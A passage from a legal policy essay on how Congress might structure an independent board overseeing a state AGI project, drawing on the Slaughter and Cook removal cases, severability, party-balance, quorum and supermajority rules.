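The majority answered that if the President had the removal power in 1789 without any grant from Congress, the power must come from the Constitution, so Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons. The majority also said that the other three members of the Sinking Fund commission were cabinet secretaries, and that the President could have removed the Vice President and Chief Justice from the commission while leaving them in their main posts. Sotomayor replied that there is no evidence that this ever happened.

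The dissent seems to have the better argument about 1789. Sotomayor cites scholars who are broadly sympathetic to the majority's view but accept that the first Congress did not decide whether it could limit the grounds for removal. The majority has a stronger argument against *Humphrey's*, because nobody in the case argued that today's FTC exercises no executive power.

The two sides also disagreed about how much Congress's long reliance on *Humphrey's* should count. Within weeks of the ruling, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to make use of it, and Congress kept relying on it in legislation for ninety years. Sotomayor called the reversal a "bait and switch". The majority replied that long use does not entitle one branch to another's power, and that the Court had struck down the legislative veto in *Chadha* despite its popularity. She answered that the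 veto broke the Constitution's explicit rules for passing laws, whereas no clause gives the President an unlimited power of removal.

Each side accused the other of having no workable limit. Slaughter had proposed that courts accept any "reasonable" restriction on removal. The majority said this would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department out of the President's control. Sotomayor observed that Congress had done nothing of the kind in nearly a century, and that the majority could not say how closely an agency must resemble the early national banks to share the Federal Reserve's exception. Both criticisms have force, but a drafter has to plan around the majority's rule because six justices support it.

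### When only the removal clause falls

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but was alarmed by the power it gave the President. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps only because it believed the President would not control them. Those powers still exist, he wrote in a concurring opinion that no other justice joined, and "they have just been reassigned to the President". A company out of favour at the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution inspired by a third.

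Congress would struggle to take back the powers it has delegated. It could delegate them with a simple majority and the President's signature, but a president who wants to keep them can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch therefore wants the courts to enforce limits on how much lawmaking Congress may hand over and to send more disputes to ordinary judges and juries. If his colleagues agree, a statute that tells an AI regulator only to keep AI "safe" could be vulnerable even if nobody challenges its removal clause.

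The danger he describes arises from severability, the legal rule for deciding whether the rest of a statute can stand when a court finds one clause invalid. In *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Seila Law*, the Court struck out the removal protection and left the agency and its powers in place. It found no sufficient reason to think Congress would have preferred no agency at all to one without that protection.

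Sotomayor suggested the reverse remedy for the FTC. If Congress had given the commission too much power over the years, a court could strike out the excess powers and keep the removal clause. The majority did not take up the suggestion, though it has some precedent. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court cured a defect in the appointment of certain officers by changing their powers.

For the example board, the usual remedy of striking down only the removal clause could be worse than having no board. Suppose the statute also let the board license training runs at private laboratories. Without removal protection, the President could replace the members, approve whatever the state project wanted and refuse licences to its competitors. The approvals would still come from a board that the public thought was independent.

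### Writing a clause that ends the powers

A drafter might try to prevent this with a clause that determines what happens if the protection fails. An ordinary version would end the board's powers. As with a sunset clause, that would be a mistake for a board whose main power is to refuse, because the director could then act without the board's consent.

It would be safer for the statute itself to prohibit large training runs, internal use of new models and their release, and to let the board lift the prohibition case by case. If a court held that the President could dismiss members at will, the board would lose that power, and the prohibition would remain until Congress passed a new law. A president who wanted the project to continue would then have to persuade Congress instead of appointing seven new board members. The choice is harder for private laboratories, because a prohibition that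 the board could not lift would shut down an industry. Congress might prefer to let the licensing power lapse and rely on other laws.

The clause could also rank the board's powers, so that a court that objected to one would strike that power first and keep the removal protection for the rest. Congress would then be instructing courts to do what Sotomayor suggested.

It is uncertain whether courts would enforce the clause. The test in the severability cases depends on what Congress would have wanted, and an explicit clause is about the best possible evidence of that. The *Slaughter* majority said the dissenters could argue for a different approach in a case that raised the question. But judges might see the clause as a penalty for using a constitutional power, particularly if a dismissal, rather than a court ruling, triggered it.

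Waiting for a ruling can also do harm, as Slaughter's fifteen months show. One compromise would be to suspend the board's power to approve as soon as any court, even in a temporary order, lets a president keep out a member dismissed without cause. That would limit the damage while the case continued, but it would also give a president, or anyone else who could bring about the right lawsuit, a new way to stop the project.

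### The example board under the test

A board that regulated private laboratories would fail at the first question, because writing safety rules for companies, licensing their training runs or fining them would be carrying out a law against private parties. The nearest existing body is probably the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor lists among the commissions likely to become purely executive agencies.

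Removal protection would probably also fail for a board that governs the state's own project, though a court would have to go a little beyond the facts of *Slaughter* to say so. Such a board looks easier to protect because it requires nothing of private parties. When it refuses a training run or an internal use, it stops a public official from using public computers. But Frank Myers, who ran a post office, did not regulate anyone either, and Slaughter herself accepted that the President must be able to dismiss an official like him. A board that directs federal staff in a federal research programme seems closer to Myers than to the Boy Scouts.

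Decisions about releasing a model fall somewhere between these cases. Withholding the model from everyone resembles managing the project, but setting the terms on which companies may use it begins to look like regulating those companies.

Inspection has the best chance of keeping removal protection. Congress could create a separate body to examine the project and report what it finds. If Congress argued that the body only gathers information for legislators, its members might keep for-cause protection. They could not stop a training run, however, and if the director refused to show them a model, they could not sue for access without exercising the kind of power that *Buckley* reserves for the executive. Still, a protected inspector would make it harder for the director to control what Congress knows. Congress would be wise to keep inspection and the governing of the state project separate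 from any licensing of private laboratories, because a ruling against licensing, the power most likely to fail, could otherwise end the protection for the other two.

Military use raises a further difficulty because the Constitution makes the President commander-in-chief. If the armed forces relied on the project's models, a board that could withhold one during a war might be interfering with command of those forces as well as with ordinary administration. Sotomayor, who dissented in *Slaughter*, wrote that nothing in *Humphrey's* would stop the Court from stepping in if Congress prevented a president from carrying out constitutional functions "in areas like war or foreign affairs". A board with a general veto over military use could therefore lose even before judges who think *Slaughter* was wrong.

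A prohibition that Congress writes into the statute has a stronger constitutional basis than removal protection. The majority itself cited *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, as proof that a president "is not all powerful". A ban on using the project's models against courts or elections would bind the President whether or not the board's members could be fired. Enforcing it would still require someone to discover the breach and someone with the legal right to sue.

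## Writing a removal clause that courts will enforce

Where the Constitution allows removal protection, its strength depends on the clause's wording and on how judges respond when a president tests it. Under the Federal Reserve Act, each governor serves a full term "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". Congress did not define cause or mention a hearing or a lawsuit. This hardly mattered for 111 years because no president tried to dismiss a governor. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) is the first ruling on such an attempt, and it shows which questions a drafter should answer in advance.

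### From a social media post to the Supreme Court

President Biden appointed the economist Lisa Cook to the Federal Reserve's board in 2022, and her present term runs to 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, who ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter on social media accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a Michigan property in 2021, before she joined the board, and a $540,000 mortgage on a Georgia property two weeks later. He also alleged that she told each lender the property would be her main home, a promise that often earns a lower interest rate. Within half an hour President Trump posted that "Cook must resign, now!!!", and on 25 August he sent her a letter dismissing her for cause.

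Cook sued three days later. On 9 September a district court ordered the Fed's chairman and board to let her remain a member while the case continued, and the D.C. Circuit left that order in place. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order, but the justices heard argument in January and refused on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four. They held that the President had to tell Cook the charges and let her answer before dismissing her, and that he could then try again. They did not decide whether he had good cause to dismiss her.

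He soon did. *Fed governor Lisa Cook slams Trump's renewed threat to fire her* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the White House gave Cook until 26 August to respond. She replied that she had called one of the properties a "vacation home" in some documents and had not meant to deceive anyone. If she leaves, the President's appointees will gain a majority on the board. In October, a month after the Fed raised interest rates against his wishes, the President set up a "committee of inquiry" to question her at a closed White House hearing and publish a transcript (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort*).

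Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). In November the two sides jointly asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). The committee then set its hearing for 14 December. Cook has declined to attend, and her lawyer says she should appear only after the panel has addressed the doubts about its fairness, according to EconoTimes' *Lisa Cook Declines Dec. 14 Hearing in White House Removal Inquiry* (2026).

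### What counts as cause

The government argued that "cause" covers any concern about an official's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, and excludes little beyond policy disagreement. Cook argued that Congress meant the grounds it had named in other statutes, namely inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the post. The Supreme Court found the first reading too broad and the second too narrow. It required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The main question is whether the stated reason shows that the official is unfit, or whether the President just wants someone more agreeable. The Court left the rest of the definition to later cases.

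A drafter who copies only the words "for cause" should not expect the same result. The majority based its high threshold for removal on the Fed's "unique historical status and role", which a new institution would not have. Justice Thomas, dissenting, called the same words the weakest removal protection available and read them to allow removal even for "slovenliness". He could cite an earlier decision that ranked them as less protective than the formula Congress wrote in 1887.

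Listing the grounds is safer, but two cases show how a list can fail. In *Reagan v. United States* (1901), the statute allowed removal for "causes prescribed by law", but Congress had never prescribed any, so the official lost. In *Shurtleff v. United States* (1903), the statute named inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, and the President dismissed a customs appraiser without alleging any of them. The Court upheld the dismissal because Congress had not clearly ruled out other reasons. The Tax Court statute rules them out with the words "but for no other cause".

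The example board's statute should also provide that a member's vote is never cause for removal. Otherwise, a president who wants a training run approved quickly could describe a member's repeated votes against it as "inefficiency".

### Conduct before taking office

Cook argued that private conduct before her appointment could not be cause for removal, and the district court agreed. The government answered that dishonesty in a financial matter bears on whether someone can be trusted to regulate banks. The Supreme Court rejected Cook's short list of grounds but did not squarely decide whether an old mortgage application could justify dismissal. Justice Alito, who dissented, read the majority as rejecting the district court's rule. But the majority also warned that, without real limits, any misstep "past or present" could become a pretext for removal, and that governors would vote with this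 in mind.

A rule that ignored all earlier conduct would protect a board member who turned out to have sold secrets before joining, but considering all of it would reward the government for searching through a member's whole life. Governments hold many records they could search. Pulte's agency, for example, had obtained the mortgage documents it used against Cook.

A reasonable compromise would allow removal for earlier conduct only if a court had convicted the member of a serious crime, or if the member had concealed the conduct from the Senate during confirmation. The President's Justice Department could still bring the prosecution, but it would have to persuade a jury.

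### Notice and a chance to answer

Cook claimed a right to be heard under both the Federal Reserve Act and the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The government pointed out that Congress knew how to require a hearing, having done so for the National Labor Relations Board in July 1935. A month later, Congress restored the Fed's removal clause, which it had accidentally dropped two years earlier. The government also suggested, without much conviction, that the President's social media post had given Cook notice.

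The Supreme Court relied on the Act alone. In *Reagan* it had said that "notice and hearing are essential" before the removal of an official with a fixed term, and the majority assumed that Congress knew this when it wrote the Act in 1913. Thomas objected that the Court was building its rule on one line from two cases in which the officials had lost. The majority requires only some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond, and a deadline. An exchange of letters may be enough, and the official has no right to meet the President.

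Such a procedure slows a dismissal and makes the President commit to reasons before a judge examines them, but it does not guarantee the official a neutral hearing. The majority mentioned that President Taft once convened a formal "committee of inquiry" before deciding whether to dismiss two customs officials, and President Trump's committee now has the same name. A drafter who wants the procedure to be more than a formality has to write stronger protections into the clause.

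The clause could have an independent examiner, perhaps a retired judge, hear the evidence and publish findings. If those findings bound the President, the clause would be harder to defend in court, because the examiner would in effect decide whether a member could be dismissed. Advisory findings would still embarrass a President who ignored them and give judges a record to work from.

### Who reviews the President's reasons

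The government argued that Congress had left the judgment about cause to the President alone, though it accepted that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all. Cook's suit depended on a court being able to review whether the stated cause was good enough, and the Supreme Court agreed with her that it could. Only the President can decide to remove a governor, but judges decide what "cause" means. They would have to interpret the word even to find that a president had given no cause. Congress could have ruled out judicial review and had not done so.

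The majority called this review "deferential" but added that judges need not be naive. It did not settle how far a court should defer on the facts, and the record did not yet contain the mortgage documents. Thomas would have presumed that the President's account was true. He also argued that Cook could not sue, because Congress had never created a right to sue. The majority answered that courts have long had power to stop officials from acting unlawfully.

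Congress can remove much of this uncertainty by giving a dismissed member an explicit right to sue, naming the court that will hear the case, and requiring that court to decide the facts for itself. The last requirement matters most, because if judges accept whatever facts a president asserts, the president can satisfy even a careful definition of cause by making an accusation that fits it.

### Who holds the seat during the lawsuit

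Finally, the government argued that a court could not put Cook back in her post while the case continued, even if her dismissal was unlawful. She would have had to wait for judgment and perhaps collect back pay. Cook asked to stay in office, and the Supreme Court held that judges may order this if an official meets the usual conditions for a preliminary injunction, such as a good chance of winning. Historically, one set of courts decided who was entitled to an office, and the courts of equity could protect the person already in it while that case was pending. Thomas read the old cases as barring any such order. He added that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

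The ruling came 308 days after the purported firing. Cook stayed in office, at first without a court order. Alito wrote in dissent that the Fed's leaders "never attempted to effectuate her removal", so for the two weeks before the injunction her position seems to have depended on their refusal to act. The Fed's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, so about seven meetings fell within the 308 days. If the government's view had prevailed, a successor might have cast Cook's votes at most of them, and a later ruling in her favour would not have changed the interest rates set there.

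Rebecca Slaughter, by contrast, spent most of her case outside the FTC. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court allowed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, to keep working while she sued. An official's chance of staying in office during a lawsuit now depends heavily on whether the removal protection looks constitutional, because a court will not grant an injunction to someone who is likely to lose.

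On the example board, one contested seat could be enough to change the outcome of a vote. Suppose four of the seven members oppose a training run. The President dismisses one of them and appoints a supporter, and the board approves the run by four votes to three. If the run takes three months, the project could finish it and use the new model to help build the next one well before day 308.

Because this board's main power is to refuse, freezing a dismissed member's seat could protect the board almost as well as keeping the member in it. If approval always takes four votes, however many members are present, and the President dismisses one of the four opponents, the vote is three to three and the run does not go ahead. The President gains the fourth vote only by filling the seat. A freeze also helps when a member may be passing model weights to a foreign government. Colleagues could suspend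 that member's access, rather than let it continue for another 308 days, without giving the President a vacancy to fill. But several frozen seats at once could leave the board unable to approve anything.

A clause for the example board might read:

1. Each member serves a fixed term. The President may remove a member for neglect of duty, malfeasance in office or lasting incapacity, but for no other cause.
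2. A member's vote, and the reasons for it, are never cause. Conduct before appointment is cause only if a court has convicted the member of a serious crime for it or the member concealed it from the Senate.
3. The President must give the member written charges and the evidence for them, allow sixty days for a reply, and publish the charges, the reply and the decision, leaving out only technical secrets.
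4. The member may sue within thirty days of the decision. The court decides the facts for itself and gives the case priority over other business.
5. The seat becomes vacant only when the member has finally lost the case or has let the deadline pass. Until then the member may continue to serve, but four other members may vote to suspend the member's access to the project.

The fifth point goes further than *Cook* because it keeps a member in office without requiring a judge to weigh the harm to each side. It is therefore the most likely to fail, so the statute should provide that an ordinary injunction remains available if it does.

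### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

Good drafting would not have saved the Fed's removal clause if the general rule of *Slaughter* had applied to it. Thomas challenged the clause in his dissent, though the government had not, and the majority answered him with a history of American central banking.

During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless, and in 1780 George Washington warned of mutiny in the army. Congress responded by chartering the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. In 1791 the first Congress under the Constitution chartered the First Bank of the United States on similar lines. Hamilton wanted it under "a private not a public Direction", because people would not trust its credit if they suspected politicians were manipulating it. The Second Bank followed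 in 1816. The President could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and the country went without a central bank through a series of financial panics until 1913.

The Supreme Court placed the Federal Reserve in the same tradition as the early banks. Commercial banks own the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose representatives help set interest rates. The majority acknowledged that the Fed is much more powerful than the early banks, but thought it enough that they all rest on the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference. In a footnote, it limited the exception, saying it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only remotely connected to monetary policy.

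Thomas answered that the first two national banks had no executive power. They did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy, and Hamilton had defended the First Bank by arguing that it would manage only its own property. But the Federal Reserve Board can write rules for commercial banks, ban people from working in banking and fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules. Thomas traced the Board's design to the German central bank, which the reformer Paul Warburg admired, and to President Wilson's insistence that a government agency be in charge of the system.

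Justice Barrett objected that the Court had decided whether the Fed's protection was constitutional in a few paragraphs, with no argument from the parties, and that the result was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. She did not give her own answer to the constitutional question. She asked how history could support both a rule that anyone who carries out a law against private parties must answer to the President and an exception to that rule, and she cited Justice Sotomayor's similar objection in *Slaughter*. The three *Slaughter* dissenters voted for the Fed's protection in *Cook*, which is consistent with their view that Congress could protect the FTC too.

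Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Kavanaugh's separate opinion gives history great weight but also emphasizes how much doubt about the Fed could disrupt the world economy. The critics seem right that history alone does not explain the result. The example of the early banks may justify independence in monetary policy, but it is a much weaker justification for independence in fining banks, a power that would count as executive in almost any other agency.

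### Looking for an AGI board's ancestor

The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts considering other exceptions may look for a precedent from the founding era. No early Congress governed anything like AGI, so a lawyer for the example board would have to argue from principle. The founders had seen a government print too much money under the pressure of war, and they put the creation of sound money partly outside the government's control. Hamilton wanted bank directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and skipping promised safety tests is a temptation of the same kind. The lawyer could add that if the Fed can inherit the First Bank's independence despite differing so much from it, a close resemblance cannot be essential.

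The argument would be stronger if the project also copied the early banks' structure, with a corporate charter and private shareholders who elected most of the directors. If the project's board regulated nobody, it would in that respect be closer to the First Bank than the Federal Reserve Board is. But this structure would give private investors, who have their own reasons to hurry, control over what may be the most powerful technology a state has ever owned.

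On the *Slaughter* majority's reasoning, the more important a power is, the stronger the case for presidential control. It would therefore be a mistake to argue simply that AGI matters at least as much as money and so deserves an equally independent board. Having the Federal Reserve approve training runs would not help either, because that job has almost nothing to do with monetary policy and nothing in the majority's footnote supports adding it.

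The government could also cite a historical precedent of its own. In 1794 Congress authorised national armouries to make and store weapons, and it put the armouries under the President's control. A secret federal project with military uses looks more like an armoury than a bank, so a court would probably favour the armoury comparison if the board were inside the government.

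## Setting seats, terms, party balance and appointing bodies

A president's control over a board depends a good deal on how many seats it has, how often they open and who has a say in filling them. This is true whether or not the president can dismiss members, since a president without that power can still wait for them to leave, and any member who is dismissed has to be replaced.

### How quickly a president can fill a board

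On a board with N seats and staggered terms of T years, an average of N/T seats open each year, so a president fills about 4N/T seats in four years. That is two of the seven seats on the Federal Reserve Board, where terms last fourteen years, and nearly three of the five at the FTC, where three is a majority. If every Fed governor served a full term, a president would need eight years to appoint four of the seven.

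Governors often leave early, however. If members stay for five years on average, seven seats produce 1.4 vacancies a year, and a president can fill four seats in under three years even though the statutory term is fourteen years. On a seven-member board like the example board, members must actually serve more than seven years on average to keep a one-term president from appointing a majority, and more than fourteen to keep a two-term president from doing so. A pension paid only to members who finish their terms might help more than longer terms.

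Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain control of twelve commissions, excluding the Fed. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority of the members, though Devins and Lewis had expected resignations to give new presidents control quickly. A majority from the president's own party came sooner, after 13 to 14 months when the White House had changed parties and one to two months when it had not.

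The timing of departures explains part of the delay. After a change of party in the presidency, commissioners from the new president's party left about eleven months before their terms ended, while those from the other party left about four and a half months early. Many of the first vacancies therefore only let the president replace fellow party members.

These averages leave out presidents who were in office when a commission began, because they appointed every member. That case is the main concern for the example board, because an AGI project might do its most consequential work within a few years, under the president who chose all seven members. Staggering the first terms, as Congress did in 1887, would even let that president fill some seats twice.

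The Senate could refuse to confirm any of the first seven members until the President offered a package of nominees that included people the opposition had proposed. But a dispute over one nominee can delay the whole package. In 2007 such a dispute left the six-seat Federal Election Commission (FEC) with three temporary appointees, two members whose terms had expired, and one vacancy.

### When more members help

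Suppose that an official puts pressure on each of seven members, that each yields with probability 0.2, and that no member's choice affects another's. The official needs at least four of them. There are 35 ways to pick four members out of seven, 21 ways to pick five, and so on, so the chance that a majority yields is

P = 35(0.2)⁴(0.8)³ + 21(0.2)⁵(0.8)² + 7(0.2)⁶(0.8) + (0.2)⁷ ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 per cent. A single director would yield 20 per cent of the time, and a three-member board about 10 per cent. Going from seven members to eleven lowers the risk only to about 1.2 per cent, and each member of a larger board feels less responsible for what it does. Numbers also make things worse if most members are weak. If each yields with probability 0.6, a three-member board gives way 65 per cent of the time and a seven-member board 71 per cent.

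The 3.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that members decide independently. Suppose that each member still yields one time in five, but half of that risk comes from something that would sway all seven at once, such as a threat to close the project. The chance of capture then rises to about 10 per cent, and adding members cannot bring it below that. The 3.3 per cent figure does not apply if an official can replace the whole board, because that official does not need to persuade any member.

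A president can become dangerous to the board well before appointing a majority of it. With two loyal members already in place, the president needs two of the other five, and the chance of getting them is 26 per cent. With three, the president needs only one of the other four, and the chance rises to 59 per cent.

### Whether party-balance rules work

Party-balance rules usually limit any one party to a bare majority of seats. Sceptics long suspected that presidents got round this limit by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, tested this on 578 presidential appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each appointee's ideology from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative).

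Under President Carter, the average gap between appointees from the president's own party and those from the other party was about 0.8. It widened under every later president in the study, reaching 1.9 under President Obama. The Carter figure is uncertain because it is based on only twenty people, but the later figures are much more reliable. The party-balance rules seem to have been putting real opponents on these boards by the 1990s.

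Feinstein and Hemel think the main reason is that conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans became hard to find. The gap did not depend on whether the opposition controlled the Senate, which suggests that senators were not the main enforcers. This is a little worrying for the example board, because a president who cares mainly about one board needs to find only three like-minded people from the other party, while a president filling dozens of seats is constrained by the shortage.

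The study shows whom presidents appointed, not how the appointees voted. Feinstein and Hemel cite an unpublished study of votes at the Federal Communications Commission by Daniel Ho, who found that a commissioner's party strongly predicted votes even after he accounted for the party of the appointing president.

A party-balance rule keeps critics on the board, but it can also help a new president gain control of it sooner. The SEC has five seats, and one term ends each June. Feinstein and Hemel point out that without the rule, President Obama could have left behind five Democrats, and President Trump would have needed until June 2019 to appoint a Republican majority. Because the rule allows at most three Democrats, one expired term could be enough. Devins and Lewis add that party loyalty has made presidents more influential than ever once their party has the majority.

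The usual wording also has gaps. It limits how many seats the largest party can hold but reserves none for the second-largest, so a president may appoint independents instead. Presidents did this in only seven of the study's 216 appointments to seats that their own party could not take. Sitting members can also change their affiliation. On the US Commission on Civil Rights, which the study excluded, two Republican members re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. The Justice Department took the view that only the other members' affiliation on the day of the new appointment counted. A drafter could close this gap by counting any party a member had belonged to in the previous five years.

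### When the president can dismiss the minority

Todd Phillips, an administrative law scholar, argues in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* that *Slaughter* made party-balance rules "a practical dead letter". That slightly overstates it, since the cap on members from one party still stops a president from filling every seat with party colleagues. But the president can leave the opposition's seats empty, which may work just as well.

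The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, has five seats and a limit of three members per party, but no law requires anyone to fill all five, according to Traders Union's *House Agriculture leaders urge CFTC appointments as Senate advances crypto market bill*. At one stage its only member was a Republican acting chair, PYMNTS reported. After a new chair, Michael Selig, took office, President Trump still had not formally named anyone to the other seats.

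Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* argues that minority members have considerable influence on how an agency operates even when the majority outvotes them. On the example board, a minority member could read the full test results and tell a congressional committee that the director's summary had left something out. A president could end this oversight by dismissing one or two members unknown to the public.

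The party-balance rule is probably safer in court than removal protection, although no court has ruled on whether such rules are constitutional. The Justice Department argued in 1989 that they interfere with the President's power of appointment. The law professor Ronald Krotoszynski and his co-authors, whose work Feinstein and Hemel discuss, objected to combining a balance rule with removal protection. By that reasoning, the rule is now easier to defend, because a president may dismiss any opponents appointed because of it.

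### Letting several institutions appoint

If different institutions fill the seats, no single official can replace the whole board. The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates works this way. It has twelve voting members: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who take turns. The directors of each Reserve Bank choose its president. A US president with four loyal governors would control the Board but would still need three more votes on the committee. This protection could weaken over time, because the Board must approve each Reserve Bank president, so a US president who controlled the Board could gradually gain control of the committee.

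The Second Bank of the United States went further by letting shareholders choose twenty directors and the President five, so the President's directors needed eight of the shareholders' directors to win a vote. An AGI project could give the outside seats to a national academy of sciences, universities or state governments instead of investors. Each has its own interests, and a president who controls their funding might pressure them first.

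However, the US Constitution rules out most of this for a federal board with real power, and a new body could not count on the tolerance that courts have shown the Reserve Banks. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010) explains that under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, while the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments may appoint inferior ones. Congress and its leaders may not appoint either kind.

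In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied the Appointments Clause to the FEC, where congressional leaders chose four of the six voting members. It held that they could not, because the commission exercised significant authority under federal law. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) dealt with removal. Congress had given the Comptroller General, its chief auditor, the deciding role in automatic budget cuts. The Court held that an officer whom Congress could remove could not carry out a law in this way.

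The closest case to the example board is *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Congress let a regional authority take over Washington's two federal airports on condition that a review board of nine members of Congress could veto its main decisions. The authority's directors chose the nine from lists that congressional leaders supplied. The Court held the arrangement unconstitutional whether the veto was an executive or a legislative power. Agents of Congress could not hold executive power, and Congress could use legislative power only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the President. Congress therefore could not give the example board's veto to its own members or to people it controlled, even though the veto is only a power to refuse.

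Nomination lists are more likely to survive a court challenge if they are advisory. For example, a congressional commission recommends candidates for Comptroller General, but the President nominates and the Senate confirms. A court might object to a statute that forced the President to choose from three names, because whoever wrote the list would have made most of the choice. The Senate could get a similar result by refusing to confirm anyone not on the list, though a later majority could abandon the practice.

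Congress has more freedom with a body that only investigates. The Commission on Civil Rights cannot regulate anyone, and congressional leaders choose four of its eight members. A separate inspectorate for the AGI project could copy this, so that the president whose project it inspects would not choose all its members. Other constitutions allow more freedom. In Germany, the federal government proposes three of the six members of the central bank's executive board, and the chamber that represents the states proposes the other three.

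### Making a dismissal stop the board

A quorum rule can discourage dismissals even though it doesn't protect members from removal. If a president breaks the quorum by dismissing a member, the board may be unable to make decisions until the Senate confirms a replacement.

Many existing rules are too loose to have this effect. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, collected the rules of 76 federal commissions and found that only 41 had a quorum requirement in their statutes. Of these, 28 required a fixed number of members or a majority of all seats, so vacancies did not lower the requirement. The FTC's founding statute set no quorum (*Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum*, 2025). Where a statute is silent, courts have mostly let commissions write their own rules, and commissions prefer rules that let them keep working. The SEC decided that if it had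 fewer than three members, those in office would be a quorum, and a federal appeals court accepted this. After President Trump dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency announced that one member could act alone.

A quorum set as a fixed number is harder to get around. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the National Labor Relations Board had delegated its powers to three members just before one of their terms expired, so that the other two could keep acting. The Supreme Court stopped them because the statute required three. But the Court did not question earlier delegations to staff, and lower courts have let staff keep using such powers after a board loses its quorum. The example board's statute should therefore forbid the board to delegate approvals. Otherwise, a director authorized to approve "minor" training runs could continue to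 do so after the board lost its quorum. The statute should also bar acting members, because President Trump used them to restore the Export-Import Bank's quorum in February 2025.

Bednar and Phillips also propose a model quorum clause, which requires three members and a current membership that includes people from at least two parties. The clause counts members in office rather than members present, so that the minority cannot block a decision by staying away. In The Bulwark, Phillips adds that the members must not have recused themselves from the matter, which seems to let a minority member block a decision by recusing instead.

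The main weakness is that some presidents would be happy to see an agency stop working, since an idle regulator leaves companies alone. Fifteen commissions lacked a quorum for at least a month between January and early October 2025, eight of them because of dismissals, so the prospect of paralysis does not seem to have deterred the president much. If the law forbids large training runs without the example board's approval, dismissing members would stop the project, which a president in a hurry would want to avoid. A president who wanted to shut the project down, or senators who wanted something in return for confirming a nominee, could still exploit the rule.

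Bednar and Phillips suggest addressing empty seats with a rule from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its members normally leave when their terms end, but may stay if leaving would deprive the board of a quorum. This helps when a president refuses to nominate anyone, but not when the president dismisses members. Bednar and Phillips argue that courts should also block any dismissal that destroys a quorum, because the President must see that the laws are carried out. They published this in the same month as *Slaughter*, and the majority's view of removal makes it hard to imagine the Supreme Court agreeing.

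Quorum rules look safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned the legitimacy of generally applicable rules about how agencies must do their work. But a two-party quorum is more targeted than most such rules, and a court might see it as an indirect penalty for dismissing opponents.

### The 2026 crypto-market bill

The CLARITY Act soon gave Congress an opportunity to try the idea. The bill, which had passed the House, would have set rules for trading digital assets and left many of the details to the SEC and the CFTC. In July 2026 Phillips urged senators to withhold those powers unless the bill also required both commissions to have members from both parties. He thought Democrats had leverage because the bill would presumably need seven of their votes in the Senate.

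Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed a simpler test that would block any new CFTC rule from taking effect until the commission had at least four members. Because no party may hold more than three seats, those four could not all come from one party. The leaders of the House Agriculture Committee urged the President to make appointments, arguing that rules from a full commission would stand up better in court than those of a single commissioner.

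On 10 September Senate Republicans released a 630-page revision of the Clarity Act, a crypto bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis said it included more than 114 provisions that Democrats had requested, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026). The bill failed a procedural vote five days later. Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* reported that Democrats said its ethics rules were too weak. The vote is therefore poor evidence of whether senators would accept a quorum rule.

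### Requiring more than a majority

A supermajority rule is stricter, because it requires someone in the minority to agree to a decision rather than just hold a seat. If no more than four of the example board's seven members could come from one party and approval took five votes, the president's party could not approve a training run alone. The rule also makes it harder for an official to win a vote by pressuring members. If two members were loyal to the official and each of the others yielded one time in five, the official would get five votes about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when four are enough. With three loyal members, requiring five votes instead of four would lower the official's chance of success from 59 to 18 per cent.

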